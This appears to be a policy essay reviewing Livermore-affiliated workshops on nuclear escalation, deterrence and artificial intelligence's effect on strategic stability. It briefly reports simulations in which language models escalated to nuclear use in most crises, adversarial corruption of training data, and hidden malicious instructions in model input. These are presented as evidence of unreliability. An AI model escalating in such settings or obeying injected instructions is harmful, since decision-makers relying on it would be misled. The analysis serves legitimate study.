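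New conventional hypersonic missiles add to this fear. They travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Combined with better surveillance, they might destroy the launchers that Russia and China move around to protect their nuclear missiles. A government that expects to lose its launchers may decide to fire as soon as it receives warning of an attack, leaving little time to discover that the warning was false.

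Advantages in space and cyberspace may also be short-lived, which tempts a country to use them before they disappear. An intrusion meant for spying can look like preparation for an attack. Faster weapons leave less time to notice that the other side is holding back. The panel compared this with October 1962, when leaders had 13 days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis.

Each step is plausible, but the summary doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Krause, Peh and Warren (2024), in *Dispatch from the 2024 STRATCOM Deterrence Symposium*, found that Russian hypersonic weapons threaten American nuclear forces no more than Russia's older weapons do. Chinese hypersonic weapons don't threaten those forces, though they could get past regional missile defences more easily. These findings don't test the 2018 argument about mobile launchers, because the United States keeps its nuclear missiles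 in silos and submarines. A test would need to examine whether American weapons could find and destroy Russian or Chinese launchers.

The same 2018 panel heard a counter-argument that the stakes were lower than in the Cold War and that a loss in one region no longer seemed like a loss everywhere. Trade between the United States and China also made conflict expensive. Anyone who understood space and cyber operations would know that a first strike there would bring significant retaliation and would not necessarily protect the attacker's own satellites and networks. Mutual vulnerability might therefore make both sides careful.

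The argument about stakes is less convincing now that Russia has invaded Ukraine, and Arroyo and colleagues described "a rising expectation of war" in December 2025. The argument about mutual vulnerability in space remains more convincing because China increasingly relies on satellites. Retaliation looks uncertain in cyberspace because Washington seldom responds in time.

In 2016, workshop participants disagreed about whether cyber attacks lead to escalation. Some thought that defenders had the advantage and that uncertain effects made cyber weapons less useful strategically. Others saw ways to use these weapons to calm a crisis. There was also concern that leaving hostile influence campaigns unanswered would invite more aggression.

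The historical record gives limited support to the calmer view. Iran retaliated for the sabotage of its centrifuges, but stayed in the same domain. Durkalec and colleagues noted in 2018 that no massive cyber escalation had yet occurred, which may mean there are lines countries don't want to cross. But restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of how countries would act in a crisis. Neither the 2016 exercise nor the 2026 game settles the question, because neither compared otherwise identical crises with and without a cyber attack.

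### From dominance to advantage

Cold War strategists hoped for "escalation dominance", a position so strong at every level of conflict that the other side could gain nothing by escalating. Participants in 2018 thought this was unrealistic against Russia or China and called it more a psychological aspiration than a feasible objective. They preferred "escalation advantage", a real or perceived edge in increasing the intensity or scope of a conflict, which a country can have without being superior at every level.

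Escalation can depend largely on what a government believes its adversary can do. During the Cold War, the United States became good at tracking Soviet surface ships, and Soviet leaders came to believe that it could also track their missile submarines in real time. This gave the United States a greater advantage than it knew. Such a belief can also make a crisis less stable, because a government that thinks its submarines are exposed has a reason to use their missiles early.

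Durkalec and colleagues acknowledge that Cold War planners never worked out how to stop escalation once it had begun. Advantages also vary by region. The large American forces stationed abroad during the Cold War made escalation threats more believable to allies, but that presence has since shrunk.

How well any of this works depends on whether the other side thinks escalation can be controlled. Juarez describes a mismatch that participants identified in 2015. American and Russian strategists treated escalation as a "third player" with its own momentum, but Chinese strategists reportedly assumed that governments start and control conflicts by deliberate choice. If so, Beijing might take a step it considers limited while Washington fears that events are already out of control.

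The 2020 workshop complicates this contrast. Participants thought that the Chinese military did not believe nuclear escalation could be controlled, and that it therefore planned to apply pressure with cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles. It was confident instead in its ability to signal with these weapons. Russia looks less afraid of losing control in this account, because its planners appeared willing to use nuclear or conventional strikes in measured steps, and participants saw little recognition of inadvertent escalation in either country's writings.

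The evidence on China is limited. Participants in 2020 said that only Xi Jinping's decisions matter on escalation and that outsiders mostly don't know what he thinks. Chinese scholars were less well connected than under his predecessor, and the officers who speak to foreigners don't take part in planning. Chinese leaders' behaviour suggested some caution about escalation.

### Deterrence after a war has begun

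CSIS's *Project Atom 2024* defines "intra-war deterrence" as influencing an enemy's actions during a conflict. An example would be persuading Russia, already at war with NATO, not to use a second nuclear weapon. According to a reading list from the Center for Global Security Research, Brad Roberts argued in 2025 that this idea should replace "escalation control" and "escalation management" as the guide for preparing for future wars. The wording matters because "control" suggests that one side can manage the whole process, whereas deterrence leaves the decision with the enemy.

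Some participants in 2020 had already outlined what such a strategy would need. Washington would make clear which acts it considers serious escalation and warn that they could raise the U.S. stake in the war and even change U.S. aims. It would have responses that hurt the enemy and keep it from benefiting, and it would offer a believable way out. One participant objected that an enemy may miss the restraint behind a limited strike or mistake it for weakness, and the 2026 game supports this objection.

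More basically, the Pentagon did not know where Russia's or China's thresholds lay, so planners could not tell which strikes the enemy would see as limited. The panels also had little to offer on how a war should end. Most wanted a lasting peace with as little damage as possible, but some wanted regime change in Moscow or Beijing as punishment and had few ideas about how to achieve it. Leaders who expect to lose power have little reason to accept a way out, so loose talk of regime change undermines the rest of the strategy.

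CGSR held a workshop on the subject in April 2024. Ertl, who took part, describes it in *Discussing the Unthinkable*. He worked in the US Navy's strategic deterrence office but wrote that he knew the subject only peripherally. One session leader said that an "intrawar" begins with the first failure of deterrence and ends with the last, "which is a nuclear exchange". Taken literally, this means that every such war ends in a nuclear exchange, although the workshop also discussed de-escalation and conditions for peace.

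According to Ertl, restoring deterrence after it has failed would probably require an overwhelming response, but such a response could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The group also discussed a nuclear "warning shot". A smaller nuclear power that fired one might appear independent, but it could reveal how much it relied on the American arsenal.

### A third nuclear power

At the December 2025 workshop, one panel argued that China's nuclear build-up could make a first strike less likely by creating a third large nuclear power. If the United States used much of its arsenal against China, it would have fewer weapons left while Russia's arsenal remained intact. Russia and China would face the same problem if either struck first. Arroyo and colleagues call this the bystander effect.

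The panel worried that this restraint would make smaller wars safer to start. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If Beijing is confident that nobody will risk a large nuclear war, it may feel freer to blockade Taiwan or even use a small nuclear weapon in the region. The panel judged that three-way competition was not stabilising overall.

The 2014 discussion of South Asia suggests another reason for concern. India built its nuclear force mainly to deter China, but Pakistan often assumes that Indian improvements are aimed at Pakistan. Similarly, an American force large enough to deter Russia and China together could look to either like preparation for a first strike.

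The 2025 panel proposed that Washington seek "optimum instability", so that adversaries could not be confident that a war they started would avoid nuclear escalation. *Give Instability a Chance?* (Rovner 2020) traces the term to a RAND report from near the end of the Cold War. The aim is for an adversary's leaders to believe that their nuclear forces are slightly insecure, which makes them cautious, but not so insecure that they lash out. The policy relies on damage limitation, meaning the ability to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and intercept some of the rest.

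Rovner doubts that anyone can find the right amount of instability. Washington would have to create a precise level of unease in foreign leaders and measure it as a crisis unfolded. The policy is also supposed to make a rival calculate more carefully while confusing its bureaucracy, and these effects may conflict. Military planners might respond to the balance of forces by spending more on defence, while political leaders under stress might act on their beliefs about American intentions. Leaders who fear enemies at home might escalate to rally support.

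Rovner also points out that large, dispersed and well-protected arsenals are poor targets. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because Russia's arsenal fits that description and China's increasingly does. Another panel at the 2025 workshop found that the cost of damage limitation was rising as adversaries hardened, hid and expanded their forces. Most participants still thought it worth paying for, partly because they expected the alternatives to cost more. Extra warheads also might not have the intended effect. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the types of forces and how they were based affected stability more than their numbers did.

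In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Keay and Peters (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to simulate a war over Taiwan, running each scenario 100 times. With more American nuclear weapons in the region, US victories rose from 21 to 35 percent of runs and Chinese victories fell from 32 to 19 percent. When the United States used nuclear weapons first, 13.7 percent of runs ended in a general nuclear exchange.

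These figures can't settle the argument, because one model controlled both sides and its instructions already contained the theory. The runs mainly show what the theory implies. In CGSR's own 2026 game, which Keay helped to summarise, the AI opponents rarely escalated, while an expert playing China invaded Taiwan and sank an American aircraft carrier with nuclear weapons. An AI opponent's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to how much instability is safe.

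Participants on the 2025 workshop's final panel preferred strategic stability as the goal for American forces. That goal is hard to reconcile with deliberately making rivals insecure, unless "stability" means security for the United States alone.

### Possible restraints

Participants in the 2018 workshop thought formal arms control was a poor fit for space and cyberspace because governments could not verify compliance. Russia and China had proposed a treaty banning weapons in space, but the draft was unclear about what counted as a weapon.

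A narrower idea was an agreement not to attack the satellites that warn of missile launches, because a country that loses them may assume that a nuclear strike is coming. But these satellites can also detect conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war would have a military reason to attack them. Participants also discussed allowing a limited number of short-range defensive weapons to protect satellites, and rules for avoiding dangerous encounters in orbit. The rules could be modeled on the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea and would not need verification.

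In cyberspace, participants saw more hope for informal restraint than for a treaty. Malware such as NotPetya and WannaCry had spread quickly and widely, and the risk of losing control of an attack might discourage governments from launching one. Participants were less hopeful about online influence campaigns, which democracies would find hard to restrict without compromising their own values.

Some people supported unilateral restraint because they thought it would put pressure on rivals to follow. Durkalec and colleagues found very little evidence for this and several cases where rivals had not followed, and restraint could also look like a lack of resolve. But they advised Washington to keep pressing for mutual restraint. In their reading list for the May 2026 workshop, Peczeli and colleagues still listed as a key question what Washington, Moscow and Beijing would want to discuss if they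 agreed to talk.

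## Artificial intelligence and strategic stability

In September 2018, CGSR and Technology for Global Security, a non-profit, held a two-day workshop on whether advances in artificial intelligence (AI) should lead the United States to change its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability. The reading list, *Assessing Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Loss, 2018), set a time frame of about a decade, to the end of the 2020s.

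*Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarises the workshop discussion among policymakers, scholars, technical experts and people from private companies. The first of five panels considered what strategic stability means and which kinds of AI matter to it. The other four compared how countries were adopting AI, then covered deterrence across domains, the battlefield, and what the US government should do.

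Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little direct evidence of AI's strategic effects and reasoned largely from the Cold War. In the near term, participants saw something like an arms race, in which each country invests because it fears what the others may gain, and so confirms the others' fears. Later, a country with a real advantage might force an enemy in a crisis to choose between escalating and losing.

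### From better surveillance to launch on warning

The most worrying argument at the workshop was that AI would improve ISR, the sensors and analysis that militaries use to find targets, until a country could locate an enemy's nuclear forces, including missiles on moving trucks. It could then destroy them with precise conventional weapons, so it would not have to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Missile defences, which AI might also improve, would intercept any missiles that survived. A country facing this threat would have good reason to adopt "launch on warning", firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. That policy carries the same risk of a false alarm as in the argument about hypersonic missiles.

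The first step now has the most support. Participants in 2018 discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to identify objects in images and video, and warned against removing people from the process to gain speed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, the Maven system, made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

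The war is evidence that AI can help a military choose targets very quickly, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI can find nuclear missiles that move and hide. If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the problem would be worse with a mobile launcher, because its last known position can be out of date within minutes.

Experts already disagreed in 2018 about whether a country could find mobile missile launchers. Paul Bracken, whose work is on Loss's reading list, argued that data analysis, computer vision and drones were making the hunt faster, cheaper and better. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, also on the list, thought accurate weapons and better sensors had undercut the two traditional ways of protecting an arsenal, hardening it and hiding it. But the workshop's advice to a threatened country included building more mobile launchers, which makes sense only if AI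 can't reliably find them.

At CGSR's January 2024 workshop on AI, panelists expected AI to help both the side that hides and the side that searches. Buchanan and colleagues describe a possible race between decoys and ways of identifying them. AI could help a decoy mimic a real launcher's emissions or a submarine's sound. AI-enabled sensors and underwater drones might make the oceans more transparent, but signals still travel poorly through salt water.

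Nearly two years later, Arroyo and colleagues still listed better tracking of mobile launchers among the things the United States would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. One panelist said that adversaries were working to deny the United States the detailed intelligence this requires. So the second step has not been proven, at least in public.

The third step, the conventional strike, looks harder against China than it did in 2018. Arroyo and colleagues report that China has strengthened its defences against precision strikes, including its means of attacking satellites and jamming signals. Participants also judged American munitions stockpiles too small for the defence of Taiwan. Using long-range missiles against nuclear launchers would leave fewer for the rest of the war.

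An attacker would rely on missile defence to intercept the missiles that survive its first strike. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. The attacker finds 90 percent of the launchers, destroys 90 percent of those, and intercepts half of the missiles fired from the rest. It destroys 81 launchers, the country fires the other 19 missiles, and nine or ten get through. If the attacker instead finds 99 percent of the launchers and destroys 99 percent of those, the country fires about two missiles and one gets through on average. A single missile could still destroy a city, and the example leaves out submarines.

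The Trump administration nevertheless wants a much larger homeland missile defence, called Golden Dome. In an article on Peczeli and colleagues' reading list for May 2026, Pranay Vaddi and John Warden argue that such defences threaten rivals' confidence in their ability to retaliate. They see this partly as an opportunity, since Washington could offer to scale the system back in return for limits on offensive weapons.

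It is unclear whether a threatened country would then adopt launch on warning. In an article included in Loss's list, Lora Saalman found that Chinese analysts worried mainly about false negatives, in which their sensors would miss a stealthy precision strike. She also pointed to alleged internal discussions of launch on warning. Making a warning system more sensitive to avoid false negatives increases the risk of false positives, which are alarms when there is no attack.

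A panelist in December 2025 named six ways adversaries were countering American damage limitation. Only one, improving command systems to allow a faster counter-strike, comes close to launch on warning. Others, such as hardening missiles and building more of them, let a government wait and still retaliate. China's build-up may therefore reduce the pressure on Beijing to fire early, though it may bring other dangers.

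### Why belief may matter before capability

Participants in 2018 thought nobody could yet carry out a successful disarming strike. They still considered the idea dangerous, because a government that merely suspects a rival of considering one may miscalculate in a crisis or start building countermeasures. Gasser and colleagues cite Vladimir Putin's boasts about new nuclear weapons that could evade defences as an example of a leader trying to keep retaliation certain.

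This argument is reasonable because a government can't inspect its rival's software and new missiles take years to build, so a cautious planner has to act before the threat is real. The Soviet Union's exaggerated fear for its submarines, which came up at the November 2018 workshop, is a precedent. Buchanan and colleagues also report that Russian analysts were closely studying how AI might help American conventional weapons destroy Russian nuclear forces.

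Fear of AI is difficult to separate from older fears, though. Moscow and Beijing worried about American precision weapons and missile defence long before AI was much use to either. Peczeli and colleagues list an article by Fiona Cunningham, who finds that American weapons for attacking nuclear forces have long driven China's nuclear modernisation. She also finds a gap between what China's nuclear experts say and what the country is building, so China may have other motives too. The belief argument explains why AI might make matters worse, but nobody at the workshops measured by how much.

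### Doubts about reliability

Other participants in 2018 thought people were exaggerating the consequences of AI. They said the technology wasn't ready for "prime time". The data were unreliable, and an algorithm designed for one task worked only within a narrow range of conditions. Neural networks made odd mistakes, and their reasoning was opaque, so an operator who got a wrong answer often couldn't tell whether the data or the model was at fault.

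An enemy could also corrupt the data deliberately. It might alter an image so slightly that neither a person nor a neural network would detect the change, but the network would misclassify the image. Gasser and colleagues compare the possible result with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a targeting error that did not involve AI but did lasting political damage.

According to the 2018 summary, these problems led the United States to keep AI out of essential security systems, particularly those with physical effects, such as weapons. Maven's role in the Iran war has made that statement out of date. The prediction that AI would need much more experimentation before it entered lethal systems and the decisions behind them is also out of date.

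A later forecast became outdated even sooner. The January 2024 summary concluded that invented answers, corrupted data and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input would keep the US government from using large language models in national security missions. During the Iran war, Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

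The sceptics were therefore wrong to expect unreliability to delay military use for long. Their reasons for caution have proved sounder, because a model that is good enough for a commander to want can still fail in ways the commander can't predict.

### Early warning and human control

AI could also make a crisis safer. Participants in 2018 thought it might improve the processing of radar signals, which would help a government tell a real attack from a false alarm. It could help defenders spot intruders in the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. A leader who trusts the warning system and expects orders to get through has less reason to fire early.

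The hope about cyber defence has weakened. Caleb Withers argues in a September 2025 report that AI has so far favoured defenders but that the newest models could tip the balance towards attackers. Defenders face rising computing bills, while attackers can use AI to plan operations, and those willing to take risks can tolerate a model that sometimes fails. Arroyo and colleagues listed the report as reading for the December workshop.

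Early warning is a harder case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says better detection strengthens deterrence only if governments manage several hazards, including people's tendency to trust machines too readily and models' tendency to produce false information. The January 2024 panel listed early warning among "low-risk" uses, beside maintenance and logistics. That seems too relaxed, because a bad sensor reading could lead a country that launches on warning to start a war, while a bad maintenance forecast may ground an aircraft.

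The 2018 participants were more confident about launch authority. They thought it highly unlikely that any leader, democratic or autocratic, would knowingly hand the decision to a machine, because leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons. Later events support this view. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who was the first head of Project Maven, sees a growing international consensus on this.

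The important word in the 2018 judgement is "knowingly". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says that automation has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades and expects the use of newer AI to grow. A president who has ten minutes to decide, using a picture of the attack assembled by software, still has formal control. The degree of real control depends on whether anyone can check that picture in time, and the Biden-Xi agreement doesn't settle this.

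Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that when most people connect AI with nuclear weapons, they first think of machines starting a nuclear war. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes further and argues that this fear draws attention away from more realistic threats. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. In CGSR's game that winter, the AI opponents rarely escalated. The difference suggests that a game's design strongly affects what the models do, and neither result is much evidence about a real command system in which people hold the launch authority.

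### The January 2024 workshop

In January 2024, CGSR brought together technology developers and security experts to discuss how AI and the security environment might shape each other. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had shifted the focus from narrow tools such as image recognition, the main topic in 2018, to general-purpose models that could work with text, images and scientific data. Participants mentioned biological weapons more often than any other threat.

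Panelists were less worried about nuclear risks than participants had been in 2018. They concluded that competition in AI and the use of AI in nuclear command systems posed little risk to stability, though they expected AI to change the nuclear landscape. They thought AI would upset stability if it greatly reduced the ability of nuclear forces to survive a first strike. Participants in 2018 had made the same argument, and the two groups differed mainly in how likely they thought its intermediate steps were.

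Participants also became more careful about measuring who was ahead in AI. The 2018 summary repeats, without a source, a claim that China was spending $300 billion on AI. In 2024 participants described spending, patents and published articles as potentially misleading measures of progress, partly because the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in inflating its successes. They thought China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, while Russia was content to adopt what others had invented. Russia's use of AI for uncrewed vehicles and command in Ukraine had so far met with little success.

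The recommendations were mostly about governance. Participants wanted the United States and its allies to set standards early and revise them often, and to consider licensing, audits and incident reporting. They also proposed using existing rules. A terrorist who gets advice on a pathogen from a chatbot still has to make and release it, and is likely to commit detectable crimes in doing so. Similarly, the laws of war apply to a weapon whether or not it contains AI.

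### Doubts about arms control

The 2018 participants had been sceptical of formal limits on AI because most of it has both civilian and military uses, which they thought would make verification nearly impossible. An inspector can count missile silos, but the software that finds launchers in satellite images may differ little from software that counts crops. But they thought AI could help verify agreements about other weapons, and that the United States, Russia and China should discuss its effects in future talks on strategic stability.

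Later writers share the concern about verification but draw different conclusions from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that countries limit themselves and use AI to strengthen human oversight. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether and stress how much the technology could add to a state's power.

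The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use is no easier to verify than other limits on AI, but it was possible because neither leader wanted to give up that control. A limit on AI for surveillance would be much harder to agree on, since each side would give up something useful in a conventional war. There may be room for talks short of a treaty. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control scholar whose work appears in Peczeli and colleagues' reading list, writes that Chinese experts have become very concerned that new technologies could accidentally start a nuclear conflict, and he suggests exploring this subject with Washington.

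### An enabling technology

The 2018 workshop concluded that AI was better understood as enabling other technologies than as disruptive in its own right. An article by Michael Horowitz on the reading list compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine. On this view, AI affects nuclear stability by improving sensors, missiles and networks, and none of its near-term uses changes the basic logic of deterrence.

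This may help to explain why none of the nine panels in December 2025, nor the closing roundtable, was devoted to AI. Arroyo and colleagues nevertheless wrote that a "super-convergence of changing technologies" had carried the world past a tipping point, without saying which technologies they meant. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Convergent Critical Technologies Part 1* describes AI as the main layer that allows other technologies to work together, which would fit the idea of a super-convergence. Participants did discuss AI in connection with particular problems. One panel noted that Russia had invaded Ukraine just as AI began to advance rapidly, and would probably need China's help to catch up.

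The May 2026 workshop on diplomacy had no AI panel either. CGSR has held separate workshops on AI and used AI players in its February 2026 game, so the two agendas do not show that it had lost interest. But the December workshop's priorities were mostly familiar ones, such as missile defence, regional nuclear weapons and secure command systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper from Livermore's sister laboratory, Los Alamos, argues by contrast that defences designed before capable machine intelligence cannot preserve national security by themselves. It calls for entirely new elements and for immediate changes at the weapons laboratories.

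Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. Her example is the idea that a rival's approach to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could create an opportunity for a disarming strike.

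If AI works mainly through other technologies, Pimpale's scenario would take time. The leading country would have to turn better software into satellites, missiles and interceptors, and participants at the December 2025 workshop heard that new American nuclear delivery systems take more than a decade to develop and deploy. An attack on the networks that carry launch orders would need far less new hardware. Withers's argument about cyber attackers makes such an attack more plausible than finding every launcher, and a government that feared it would also have a reason to launch early.
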